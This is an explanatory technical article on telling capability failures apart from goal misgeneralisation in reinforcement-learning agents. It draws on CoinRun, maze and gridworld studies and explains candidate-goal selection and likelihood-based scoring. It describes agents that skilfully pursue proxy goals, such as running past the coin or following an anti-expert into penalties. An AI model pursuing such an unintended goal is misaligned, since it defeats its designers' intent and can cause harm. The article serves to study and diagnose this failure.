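# Fitting candidate goals to an agent's behaviour outside its training environments

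## Background: two ways to fail in a new environment

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts it to earn more of them. Agents often do badly in environments unlike those they trained in. An agent may stop acting competently and walk into walls, fall down holes or stand still. It may also keep its skills but use them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. One way to find out what went wrong is to record what the agent does, propose goals it might be pursuing, and calculate how well each goal predicts the recorded actions.

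### Learning from reward

At each time step the agent receives a description of the environment's *state* and picks an *action*. One step later it receives a number, the *reward*, and enters a new state. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets up the problem this way. In a maze, the state would be the layout of the walls and the positions of the agent and the prize, the actions would be moves up, down, left and right, and the reward might be 1 for reaching the prize and 0 otherwise. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and is often partly random. A single run, such as one trip through the maze, is an *episode*, and the record of its states and actions is a *trajectory*.

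Training looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible on average. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the quantity to maximise as

V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

where s₀ is the starting state, R is the *reward function*, which gives the reward for taking action a in state s, and E is the average over everything that chance can do in the environment or in the policy. Designers often shrink later rewards a little as well, so that a quick success beats a slow one. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used a factor of 0.999 per step for CoinRun, a video game they built for testing agents. They put the time an ideal player needs for a level at between 50 and 500 steps, which means that the prize keeps about 95% of its value on the quickest levels and about 61% on the slowest.

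A reward function specifies what the designer wants and leaves the method to the agent. The function can be wrong. In the textbook's example, a chess program earns reward for capturing pieces and might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure because it can happen even when the reward function is correct.

An agent trained on only a handful of levels learns very little, because it can memorise them. Cobbe, Klimov and their co-authors found that CoinRun agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels scored much worse on unseen levels than on familiar ones, and a difference remained even at 16,000. The usual solution is to have a program generate the levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) did this for Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun and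 a maze game. They also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels. These agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the order was random, their performance showed that they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

The test levels in these studies were new to the agent, but they came from the same generator as the training levels, so whatever was always true in training was still true in the test. In an *out-of-distribution* test, the environments differ systematically from the training environments, so something that was always true in training is no longer true.

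### The coin and the cheese

In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past saws, pacing enemies and chasms to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The agent controlling the character sees the game as a 64 by 64 pixel image. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with a reward of 10 for each coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

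In the maze game, a mouse looks for a single piece of cheese in a maze of between 3 by 3 and 25 by 25 cells. Procgen's standard version puts the cheese in a random spot. Langosco and colleagues changed the training levels so that the cheese was always in the top-right corner, then placed it at random again for the test.

Both agents mostly went to where the prize had been in training. The researchers had to fix the prize's location in the maze themselves, but the standard CoinRun game already puts the coin at the far right. Even 100,000 levels from a generator designed for variety gave the agent no evidence that the coin could be anywhere else.

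### The same score for different failures

In a *capability failure*, an agent stops behaving competently in a new environment and pursues no goal effectively. In *goal misgeneralisation*, it competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. Both can occur in CoinRun. In slides on the same work, Langosco and colleagues compared a capability failure, in which they had changed the contrast of the agent's input image, with the agent that runs capably past the coin.

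In the original rules, an episode ends when the character dies, touches the coin, or reaches 1,000 steps. A character scores 0 if it hits the first saw, but also if it clears every obstacle, misses the coin and waits at the end of the level until time runs out.

Averaging over many levels does not help distinguish the two failures. Suppose a coin is worth 10 points. A confused agent stumbles into the coin on 30 of 100 test levels and dies on the rest, while a second agent runs to the end of all 100 and touches the coin by chance on 30 of them. Both average 3 points. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the standard measure of how well an agent copes with new levels, which is the average training score minus the average test score. If both agents scored a perfect 10 in training, both have a gap of 7. Accidental coins also complicate real experiments.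 Langosco and colleagues had to work out how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it anyway, so that they had a baseline for their results.

One agent's trajectories would show the character dying all over the level, while the other's would show it jumping over saws and chasms with apparent skill. This difference is the reason for going back to the recordings.

A single agent can fail in both ways, depending on what changes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. In training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they left its view alone and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres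 in a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided obstacles as it followed the anti-expert, and it kept collecting penalties even though it could observe them.

Researchers disagree somewhat about which failures count as goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues require only that the agent earn little reward and behave as if it were optimising some other reward. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be *capable* of the intended task in the new environment, by which they provisionally mean that a little further tuning would get it to do the task well. Suppose a maze agent goes to the corner instead of the cheese, having never learned to notice cheese because it didn't need to in training. This is goal misgeneralisation on the looser definition, but on the stricter one it depends on how quickly the agent could learn about cheese, which can't be determined from recordings of its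 present behaviour. Anyone working from trajectories alone therefore needs to use the looser definition.

### Intended, proxy and candidate goals

The *intended objective* is the reward the designer trained the agent on, such as reaching the coin or reaching the cheese. A *proxy goal* is a goal that earns high reward in training but requires different behaviour from the intended objective elsewhere, such as "reach the right-hand end" or "reach the top-right corner". A *candidate goal* is any reward function that an investigator proposes to test as the goal the agent is pursuing. The candidates should include the intended objective and any proxy goals the investigator can think of.

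All of this concerns behaviour, so proposing "reach the corner" as a candidate goal means asking whether the mouse acts as it would if it were pursuing that goal. We can ask this without assuming that the network contains a representation of the corner or a wish to be there. Shah and colleagues state explicitly that their definition requires neither.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why training can fail to rule out a proxy by dividing levels into two types. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended objective, as in a maze with the cheese in the corner. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy is not best for the intended objective, as in most mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

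Suppose the total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training levels distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly then has an average shortfall of at most α, because it loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, within some tolerance ε, so the proxy-seeking policy counts as a success if α is no larger than ε. In the CoinRun and corner-maze experiments α was zero, so there was no shortfall for training to correct.

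This argument shows only that a proxy can survive training. Which policy training produces depends on what is easy to learn with the given network and training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld, a simple map of squares, where the agent always starts in one place and the goal is always in another. Policies that behave identically in training can then behave differently when the start or goal moves. One goes to the old goal location from anywhere on the map, another follows a single memorised path and moves at random off it, and a third finds the goal wherever it is.

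### What hangs on the difference

Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal "might be more dangerous" than one that loses its skills. An agent that has lost its skills causes accidents, but one that competently pursues the wrong goal may reach arbitrarily bad states that a less capable agent would be unlikely ever to reach. Their own games do not show this difference, because the agent loses 10 points whether it runs past a coin or falls on a saw.

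The sphere-visiting agent is better evidence because its world contains penalties. According to Shah and colleagues, doing nothing or moving at random there usually brings a total of 0 or 1, while faithfully following the anti-expert brings a heavily negative total, so the agent's skill made the result worse than having no skill. This is only one agent in one simulated world, and how much worse competent failure is must depend on how much harm the environment allows.

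The remedies differ too. More training levels help with capability failures, and so do standard techniques against memorising. Cobbe, Klimov and their co-authors improved scores on unseen CoinRun levels with techniques that included blanking out patches of the picture during training. These remedies don't correct a proxy goal if the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, however many levels there are. Adding distinguishing levels does help. Langosco and colleagues got much better results after placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, though the share needed varies. In a different environment, a corner maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues still saw goal misgeneralisation under ordinary training until roughly 10% of the levels were distinguishing. They got better results when an adversary chose the training levels on which the agent fell furthest short of what was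 achievable.

So a wrong diagnosis wastes effort and could also do harm. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a warning by Ngo and colleagues that techniques which make an agent's capabilities more robust without changing its goal could worsen outcomes, because the agent would use the extra capability to pursue the wrong goal.

### Which goals, and how to judge them

Fitting goals to an agent is useful only if the agent behaves coherently outside training. Some recent evidence suggests that many agents do, at least in simple worlds. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Some were trained on one object and most on two in succession. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes with two objects at once, which training had not prepared it for, and counted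 which object it reached first over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairings. For each agent, they fitted a single score per object to three quarters of the data and used the scores to predict the agent's more frequent choice in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the agents' choices were quite orderly even though nothing in training had constrained them. However, this figure leaves out how often an agent reached neither object, and a ranking of objects is not yet an account of the agent's goal.

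Several accounts of the CoinRun agent's behaviour are consistent with it running past the coin. The agent may be heading for the end of the level, heading for the wall there, or simply moving right. It may also have no real goal and follow a rule like "press right, and jump when something is in the way", which would get a character through a fair number of levels. An investigator with a set of trajectories therefore has to decide which goals to try, and then needs a way to judge which of them, if any, explains the behaviour.

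## Choosing the candidate goals

For almost any behaviour there is some reward function that makes it optimal, so an investigator who tries enough reward functions will eventually find one that fits. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the agent has that goal, unless the candidate was a sensible guess beforehand. Pursuing a sensible candidate would have earned the agent high reward in training, and would lead to different actions from pursuing the intended objective in at least some test environments. The agent must also be able to affect whether the goal is achieved, and the investigator must choose the candidate before looking at the test trajectories.

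### Conditions on a candidate

The agent did well in training, so a goal that would have made it do badly there is a poor explanation of its behaviour. The blog post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) applies this test to Monster Gridworld, a simulated world where an agent earns points for apples while five monsters chase it. A monster destroys the agent on contact unless the agent has a shield, in which case the monster dies and the shield is used up. "Collect apples" fails the test because the monsters would soon catch the agent, and "collect shields" fails because it earns no points. Both "collect shields and apples" and "collect exactly five shields, then apples" pass. In a longer test run, the agent kept collecting shields after all the monsters had gone, which fits "collect shields and apples" much better than the five-shield version.

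A candidate goal should stay on the list even if pursuing it loses a little reward in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained maze agents with the cheese at a random spot within a region around the top-right corner, so heading for the corner didn't always work. The agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

Each candidate goal other than the intended objective needs to predict different actions from that objective, because trajectories can't separate two goals that lead to the same actions. Rival candidates also need to differ from each other somewhere. "Reach the end wall" and "move right" agree throughout an ordinary CoinRun level. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues had to build levels where the character could pass through the end wall.

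The agent must be able to affect how well a candidate goal is achieved, because otherwise the goal can't predict its actions. For example, "be in a level with few saws" can't predict what the CoinRun agent does, because the level generator fixes the number of saws before the first move and no action serves the goal better than any other. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better a goal predicts an agent's actions than uniform random choice does. MEG is zero if the agent's decisions don't affect anything the reward depends on.

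A candidate can also fail this condition in some levels and pass it in others. In some of the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated, walls block the mouse from the cheese. A mouse that walks to the corner of such a maze could not have reached the cheese anyway, so its trajectory is poor evidence against the cheese as its goal.

The last condition, fixing the candidates in advance, guards against tailoring them to the recordings. If the character happens to stop beside the third saw in one recording, "reach the third saw" will fit that recording very well but be worthless as a candidate. Brown and Young rule this out by trying to predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments from its training pipeline. Investigators can still take ideas from test recordings, as long as they judge those ideas on new ones.

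### Proxy goals defined exactly

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a formal account of where a proxy and the intended objective agree and differ. Write R for the intended reward and P for the proxy reward. Write V_R(π, θ) for the total discounted reward that policy π collects on average in level θ when R is the reward, and V_P(π, θ) for the same quantity under P. A level θ is *non-distinguishing* if

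argmax_π V_P(π, θ) ⊆ argmax_π V_R(π, θ)

so that the best policies for the proxy are all among the best for the intended objective. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best achievable result on the intended objective. When C is zero, every level is one or the other. When C is larger, there may be levels in between, where pursuing the proxy costs something but never more than C.

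A policy that pursues the proxy can pass training if distinguishing levels are rare enough there. The intended reward it then loses in deployment depends on β, the share of deployment levels that are C-distinguishing. If all other deployment levels are non-distinguishing and total rewards lie between 0 and 1, at least one such policy falls more than β × C short of the best possible intended reward. For example, if β is 0.9 and C is 0.5, it falls short by more than 0.45.

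In one version of the maze, the cheese sits in the top-left corner during training. Moving the cheese elsewhere usually makes the maze distinguishing, because a mouse could go to the corner and stay there until time runs out without reaching the cheese. But if the cheese is walled off, the maze is non-distinguishing, because every policy gets no reward.

The definition of a distinguishing level is slightly too broad for diagnosing an agent. Suppose that the cheese is within reach and the *corner* is walled off. Every policy is then equally good for the corner goal, including policies that avoid the cheese, so the maze counts as distinguishing. But the corner goal predicts no particular action there, so a recording gives little evidence of whether the mouse was seeking the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the full term "*possibly* proxy distinguishing" because they wanted to know whether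 training in a level can discourage the proxy. An investigator should look for levels in which both targets are within reach and the routes to them diverge early.

The exact wording of a proxy matters too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the corner reward only the first time the mouse steps into the corner, so the state needs a flag that records whether it has been there. After that visit, all actions are equally good under this goal. A mouse pursuing a reward for every step spent in the corner would stay there. In training, the best path is the same under both versions, because the episode ends when the mouse gets the cheese.

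### Candidates from training

The training environment is the most natural place to look for candidates. For each event that earned reward, an investigator can list everything that was always true of it: its direction from the start, its location, its colour and shape, and what stood next to it. Langosco and colleagues sort their cases in much the same way. Moving right in CoinRun is a directional proxy, and the corner of the maze is a location proxy.

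One experiment tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape. The agent was trained in mazes where the prize was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, then offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. "Reach the yellow object" and "reach the line" had both fitted training perfectly, so the reward gave the agent no reason to favour yellow.

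This kind of list can get long, so it would help to know which proxies an agent is likely to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies that use simpler features than the intended objective, or that offer reward more often. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* argues that training is more likely to produce a simple goal because such a goal fixes fewer of a network's parameters and leaves the rest free, so more settings of the network produce it. On this view, an agent is more likely to learn "go to the end of the level" than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", though both succeed in training.

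The post offers this as a guess and reports no experiments on it. One commenter replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more. The post's own example also complicates the guess, since its tree-chopping agent first chopped indiscriminately and later learned to chop only when more than six trees remained. It is reasonable to try simpler candidates first, but a candidate's complexity is a weak reason to leave it out.

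Candidate goals can also come from steps that helped the agent get reward, such as collecting shields in Monster Gridworld, or keys in a maze where the agent needs them to open rewarding chests. These candidates need care because they tend to fit well even when the agent is pursuing something that the step leads to. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, the best goal defined on the intermediate variable predicts the decisions at least as well as the best goal defined on the outcome. For instance, if a mouse can get cheese only by being in a certain place, some goal about places will predict its decisions at least as well as any goal about cheese. To find out whether the agent pursues a step for its own sake, the investigator needs an environment where the step is no longer useful, such as Monster Gridworld without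 the monsters.

### Candidates from a systematic search

An investigator can also define a whole family of rewards and search it. Langosco and colleagues did this in a simple 20 by 20 gridworld by making *every accessible square* a candidate. The reward for square s is

R_s(s′) = 1 if s′ = s, and 0 otherwise

where s′ is the square the agent is in. They added one more candidate for the true goal, because its position could change from one trajectory to the next and no fixed square could stand for it. Each candidate started with the same probability. This list contains the old goal location whether or not anyone suspected it. It leaves out directions, colours and anything else that isn't a place.

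*Weighted sums of features* cover more ground. The investigator chooses features f₁, f₂ and so on, such as "the mouse is at the cheese" and "the mouse is in the corner", and assumes that the reward is

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …

An algorithm then finds the weights that best explain the behaviour. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. MacDermott and colleagues built MEG by adapting one of its standard methods, which handles only weighted sums. The weights are easy to read and can express a mixture of goals. But a weighted sum of separate features for shields and monsters can't express "collect shields while monsters exist", because the value of a shield depends on whether there are monsters. Someone has to think of the combination and add it as a feature.

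A *neural network* can learn such combinations. MacDermott and colleagues used a small network, with one hidden layer of 256 units, to map each state to a reward. They adjusted the network and the assumed reliability of the agent together until the predictions stopped improving. This search may miss the best network, so the result is only a lower bound on how well a goal of this kind could predict the behaviour. The resulting reward function is also a large set of numbers, and the investigator still has to work out what it rewards.

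### Reward programs written by a language model

A reward written as computer code can be flexible and still readable. *GRACE* (short for "Generating Rewards As Code"; Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model can write such code from examples of behaviour. The method needs a set of expert trajectories, in which a person or agent does the task well, and a set of negative trajectories, which at first come from an agent acting at random. It then goes through three phases.

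1. The language model reads some of the trajectories and writes an initial population of reward functions in Python. Each takes a state and returns a number, which should be high for expert states and low for negative ones.
2. An evolutionary search improves the population. The program scores every function for fitness and picks functions to modify, favouring fitter ones. It shows the language model the code of each chosen function along with states that the function handled badly and the values it gave them. The model writes a revised version, and only the fittest functions survive into the next round.
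3. A new agent trains on the best reward function. Its trajectories join the negative set, since they may contain cases that the function wrongly rewards, and the search resumes.

The fitness of a reward function r is

f(r) = E_expert[ log D_r(s) ] + E_negative[ log(1 − D_r(s)) ]

where D_r(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s)), and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action taken. D_r(s) is near 1 when the reward for a state is high and near 0 when it is very low, so a function does well by separating the two sets of states.

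Sapora and colleagues tried GRACE on 20 tasks in BabyAI, a set of grid-based rooms with doors, keys and balls. With eight expert trajectories per task, the programs gave every expert state a higher value than every negative state, including in trajectories that the search had not used. A single agent trained on GRACE's reward for many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for one trained on the true reward. An agent trained by GAIL, an older method of learning from demonstrations, succeeded 31% of the time, even with 2,000 expert trajectories per task. But on a new task, opening the door that matches a key, GRACE's agent succeeded 35% of the time and the true-reward agent 79%. With a simulated humanoid robot, whose state is a long array of numbers, GRACE scored below GAIL when GAIL had 200 trajectories.

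Some of GRACE's mistakes are proxy goals. In a task where the agent had to open two doors in a set order, GRACE often produced a reward that ignored the order. This may be because in BabyAI the researchers counted only the last state of each expert trajectory as a success, and both doors are open in that state whichever was opened first. In a task of moving two balls to the correct rooms, some programs rewarded picking up and dropping both balls and ignored where they landed. Sapora and colleagues could fix these errors by adding a suitable negative trajectory, which serves the same purpose as a distinguishing level.

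Sapora and colleagues built GRACE to recover rewards from expert demonstrations, not to diagnose failed agents. It relies on the demonstrator being good at the task, and it returns only the best program. An investigator could adapt it by giving it the agent's successful *training* trajectories and keeping every program that separates the states well. Those programs would then be the candidates in the test, which would satisfy the condition of fixing candidates in advance. This would work better on a description of the CoinRun level than on the pixels the agent sees, because Sapora and colleagues found code poorly suited to images.

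### Rewards that fit everything

The larger the family of rewards, the closer it comes to including one that fits trivially. Take any deterministic policy π, meaning one that always chooses the same action in the same state, and define

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

An action-matching reward gives an agent a point each time it takes the action its policy chooses, so that policy is the unique best one for the reward. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy is therefore maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. An agent that walks into a wall until time runs out and an agent that crosses a maze to the corner fit their own action-matching rewards equally well. If the candidate goals included this reward, every capability failure would look like the pursuit of a goal. The reward also can't predict behaviour, because nobody can specify it for a state until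 they know what the agent does there.

MacDermott and colleagues deal with the problem by defining rewards over states only. The reward can then depend on where the mouse is or whether it has the cheese, but not on which button it pressed. Most candidates can still be expressed this way. For example, "move right" becomes a reward for increasing the character's horizontal position, which requires only a record of the character's position one step earlier.

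The restriction doesn't remove every trivial fit. The goal "be in this cell" fits the behaviour of an agent stuck against a wall, and a flexible enough reward function could assign reward to each cell along a recorded route. The best protection is to require one reward function to explain trajectories from many levels. A cell where the mouse got stuck in one maze will usually be ordinary corridor in the next, and a mouse with no goal will walk straight through it.

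MacDermott and colleagues mention an alternative remedy, which is to *penalise complex goals*. An action-matching reward generally needs an entry for every state, while "reach the top-right corner" takes one line of code and covers every maze. The investigator can give goals with long descriptions a lower starting probability, so that they must fit the behaviour much better to be preferred. However, the penalty depends on the language used to describe the goals. The corner goal has a short description only if the language already has a word for "corner", and the goals that are simple to represent in an agent's network may be quite different.

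The two remedies work well together. Restricting rewards to states rules out the most problematic candidates, which reward actions directly, and a complexity penalty discourages state rewards that merely reward each state along a route.

### A short list or an open one

A short list of hand-picked candidates is easy to interpret but may omit the true goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG can be misleadingly low if an agent pursues something that nobody thought to measure. If an agent skilfully heads for an object that isn't on the list, all the candidates will fit badly and the investigator may wrongly diagnose a capability failure.

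An open list has the opposite weakness. Suppose each wrong candidate has a 1% chance of fitting a handful of trajectories well by luck. The chance that at least one does so is about 5% with five wrong candidates and about 98% with 400, roughly the number of squares in a 20 by 20 grid. This overstates the risk somewhat, because it treats the candidates as independent when neighbouring squares make similar predictions. Still, a fair comparison has to account for the length of the list by requiring a better fit from the best of 400 candidates than from the best of five.

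Open lists can also favour a wrong goal that resembles the right one. MacDermott and colleagues showed this in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid with a cliff along the top and a goal in the top-right corner. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and computed the optimal policy each time, so they knew which reward the policy optimised. As the goal grew, that reward predicted the policy less well, because more ways of behaving would have satisfied it. The neural-network reward still scored highly. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicted its path better than the true reward did.

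For CoinRun and the maze, it is better to start with a short list. The training levels are simple enough for an investigator to work out what coincided with the reward, and each candidate will have a plain meaning. An open search is then useful as a check. If an unlisted square or program fits far better than everything on the list, the investigator has probably missed something and should test that square or program on new trajectories.

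### Candidates for CoinRun and the maze

"Reach the end of the level" is too vague for the CoinRun list because it could mean "reach the end wall" or, if the level ends at the furthest point the character can get to, nearly the same thing as "move right". The table gives each candidate's prediction at two moments: when the character has just jumped over a coin and landed to the right of the coin, and when it has left the coin behind and reached an end wall that it can pass through.

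| Candidate goal in CoinRun | Just past the coin | At the passable end wall |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Turn back to the left | Turn back to the left |
| Reach the end wall | Continue right | Stay at the wall |
| Move right | Continue right | Go through the wall |

In the maze, the first moment is when the mouse reaches a junction with three exits. The left exit leads to the cheese, the lower exit winds round to the top-right corner, and the right exit is a dead end. The second moment is when the mouse is in the top-right corner and the cheese is elsewhere, still uneaten.

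| Candidate goal in the maze | At the junction | In the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Go left | Leave for the cheese |
| Reach the corner once | Go down | No particular action |
| Be in the corner for as long as possible | Go down | Stay |
| Move up and to the right | Go right, into the dead end | Push against the walls above and to the right |

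## Calculating how well a goal explains a trajectory

Real agents make mistakes, so few recordings match any goal's predictions perfectly, and an investigator needs to measure how well each candidate goal fits. The simplest measures describe an episode's outcome. A *likelihood*, the probability that an explanation assigns to the observed actions, takes more work to calculate but uses every action in the recording.

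A small example helps to compare these scores. An agent starts at (1,1), the bottom-left square of an open 5 by 5 grid, where coordinates give the column and then the row. It can move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it runs into the edge. It moves right, up, right, up, right, up, right, up, which takes it to the top-right corner at (5,5). The two candidate goals are to reach that corner and to reach some cheese in the top-left corner, at (1,5).

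### Simple scores

The quickest way to score a candidate goal is by where the episode ended. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted an episode as goal misgeneralisation if the agent reached the end of the level without the coin, and as a capability failure if it died or got stuck. They counted capability failures on the training levels and goal misgeneralisation on the test levels, so the two counts describe different episodes. On the grid, the agent ended in the corner, which favours the corner goal.

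This score does not depend on how the agent got there. An agent that moves at random will eventually visit every square of a small grid, including the corner.

*Path length divided by the shortest possible path* takes some account of skill. The agent on the grid reached the corner in eight steps, the fewest possible, so its ratio is 1. But the ratio is also 1 for every square it passed through on the way, and the cheese has no ratio because the agent never reached it.

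A high ratio of steps taken to steps needed can be misleading too. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) moved a triangle around a gridworld containing four coloured balloons. In one trajectory it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when it needed only 36. Their calculation still strongly favoured a goal as the explanation, because the balloon was hard to reach and few other ways of moving would have got there. A longer path can even be the better one. In MacDermott and colleagues' CliffWorld, a gust of wind pushes the agent one square towards the cliff on 30% of moves, so the agent may do better to take a longer path further from the edge.

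The third simple score is the *reward earned under the candidate goal*. If reaching the target is worth 1, the agent on the grid earns 1 under the corner goal and 0 under the cheese goal. This score works for any reward function, but it doesn't show how hard the reward was to get. The agent would also earn full reward under the goal "leave the bottom row", but so would almost any agent that moved about for a while. A score of 0 is also ambiguous, as in CoinRun, where skilful and clumsy failures score the same.

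### From a goal to a likelihood

A likelihood avoids these problems because it depends on the choices the agent made and on the alternatives it had each time. The calculation has three steps:

1. Solve the environment for the candidate goal, which means working out how good each action is in each state for an agent with that goal.
2. Turn those values into action probabilities, using a *behaviour model* that allows for mistakes.
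3. Multiply together the probabilities of the actions that the agent took.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed that people infer each other's goals in much this way. *Inverse planning* means inferring a goal from actions, the reverse of choosing actions to reach a goal.

The first step usually relies on *action values*. The value Q*(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies

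Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max_a′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

where r is the reward for the move, s′ is the next state, and γ, slightly below 1, is the discount factor for later rewards. A program can start with every value at zero and apply this formula to all the states again and again until the values stop changing.

Suppose the cheese on the grid is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. From the starting square, moving up is worth 0.73, because the agent can then reach the cheese on its fourth move. Moving left or down is worth 0.66, because the agent hits the edge and loses a move. Moving right is worth 0.59, because the agent then has to come back. Without the discount, and with no time limit, all four moves would be worth 1, because the agent could still get the cheese after any of them.

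This step takes the layout of the environment into account, because the same trajectory can support different goals in different layouts. Baker and his co-authors showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze and asked which of three marked goals it was heading for. In one layout, the dot went round a solid wall, and people thought goals A and B were about equally likely until it had passed the wall. In another, the dot took the same path, but the wall had a gap that offered a shorter route to B. People then thought B was significantly less likely, because a dot heading for B would have used the gap. The simple scores can't capture this because they don't account for routes that the agent turned down.

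In the third step, the likelihood of a trajectory with T actions is

P(actions | goal) = π(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the behaviour model gives to action a in state s. The environment may also involve chance, such as a gust of wind, but those probabilities are the same whatever the agent's goal, so they can stay out of the product. An unlucky gust therefore doesn't count against a goal in the way that it lengthens a path.

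Multiplying the probabilities of the individual actions is valid only if the agent's policy stays the same throughout the trajectory and depends only on the current state. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) states this assumption explicitly. It fails if the agent changes its goal halfway through or acts on a memory of something that the recorded state leaves out.

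The product of many probabilities is tiny, so investigators usually work with its natural logarithm, the log-likelihood, measured in *nats*. Log-likelihoods are never positive, and values closer to zero indicate a better fit. Each uniformly random choice among four actions lowers the log-likelihood by ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, so eight random moves have a log-likelihood of −11.09. Longer trajectories have lower log-likelihoods under almost any explanation, so a value like −11.09 is useful only when compared with the value for another explanation of the same actions.

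### The error-rate model

The second step needs a rule for how often the agent errs. Orseau and colleagues assume that the agent picks one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, the *error rate*. If there are A actions and k of them are tied for best in state s, then

π(a|s) = (1 − ε) / k if a is one of the best actions

π(a|s) = ε / (A − k) if it is not

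This differs slightly from the usual "epsilon-greedy" rule in reinforcement learning, where the random choice can also land on the best action. Excluding the best action from the random choice makes it easy to average over all error rates.

The formula needs an exception when all the actions are equally good, since no action is then wrong. This happens with the goal "reach the corner once" after the mouse has been there. Each action should then get probability 1/A.

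To average over error rates, suppose that the agent chose a best action on m of its T steps and another action on the remaining n. The error rate then enters the likelihood only as (1 − ε)^m × ε^n. If every error rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the average of this term is

∫₀¹ (1 − ε)^m ε^n dε = m! n! / (T + 1)!

The full likelihood is this number multiplied by 1/k for each step where the agent chose well and by 1/(A − k) for each step where it chose badly. An investigator therefore only has to count the good and bad choices and record how many actions were tied at each step.

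Orseau and his co-authors applied this to the triangle that took 66 steps to the blue balloon. Giving the four balloons equal starting probability, they got a log-likelihood of −72.0. Sixty-six random moves would have a log-likelihood of −91.5. A goal predicts the triangle's moves much better than chance does, despite the detours.

### The grid example in full

For the corner goal, right and up are tied for best move until the agent reaches the right-hand edge, where up is the only best move. For the cheese goal, up is the only best move in the left-hand column, and up and left are tied everywhere else on the agent's path. The table gives the probability of each move under each goal.

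| Square | Move | If the goal is the corner | If the goal is the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | Right | (1 − ε)/2 | ε/3 |
| (2,1) | Up | (1 − ε)/2 | (1 − ε)/2 |
| (2,2) | Right | (1 − ε)/2 | ε/2 |
| (3,2) | Up | (1 − ε)/2 | (1 − ε)/2 |
| (3,3) | Right | (1 − ε)/2 | ε/2 |
| (4,3) | Up | (1 − ε)/2 | (1 − ε)/2 |
| (4,4) | Right | (1 − ε)/2 | ε/2 |
| (5,4) | Up | 1 − ε | (1 − ε)/2 |

Under the corner goal all eight moves are good, and seven of them are one of two tied moves. The product is (1 − ε)⁸ / 2⁷. The average of (1 − ε)⁸ over all error rates is 8! × 0! / 9!, which is 1/9. The likelihood is therefore

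1/9 × 1/128 = 1/1,152

and its logarithm is −ln 9 − 7 ln 2 = −7.05.

Under the cheese goal, four moves are good and four are bad. The product is ε⁴(1 − ε)⁴ / (3 × 2⁷), and the average of ε⁴(1 − ε)⁴ is 4! × 4! / 9!, which is 1/630. The likelihood is

1/630 × 1/384 = 1/241,920

and its logarithm is −ln 630 − ln 3 − 7 ln 2 = −12.40.

Uniform random choice gives each move a probability of 1/4. The likelihood is 1/65,536, and its logarithm is −8 ln 4 = −11.09.

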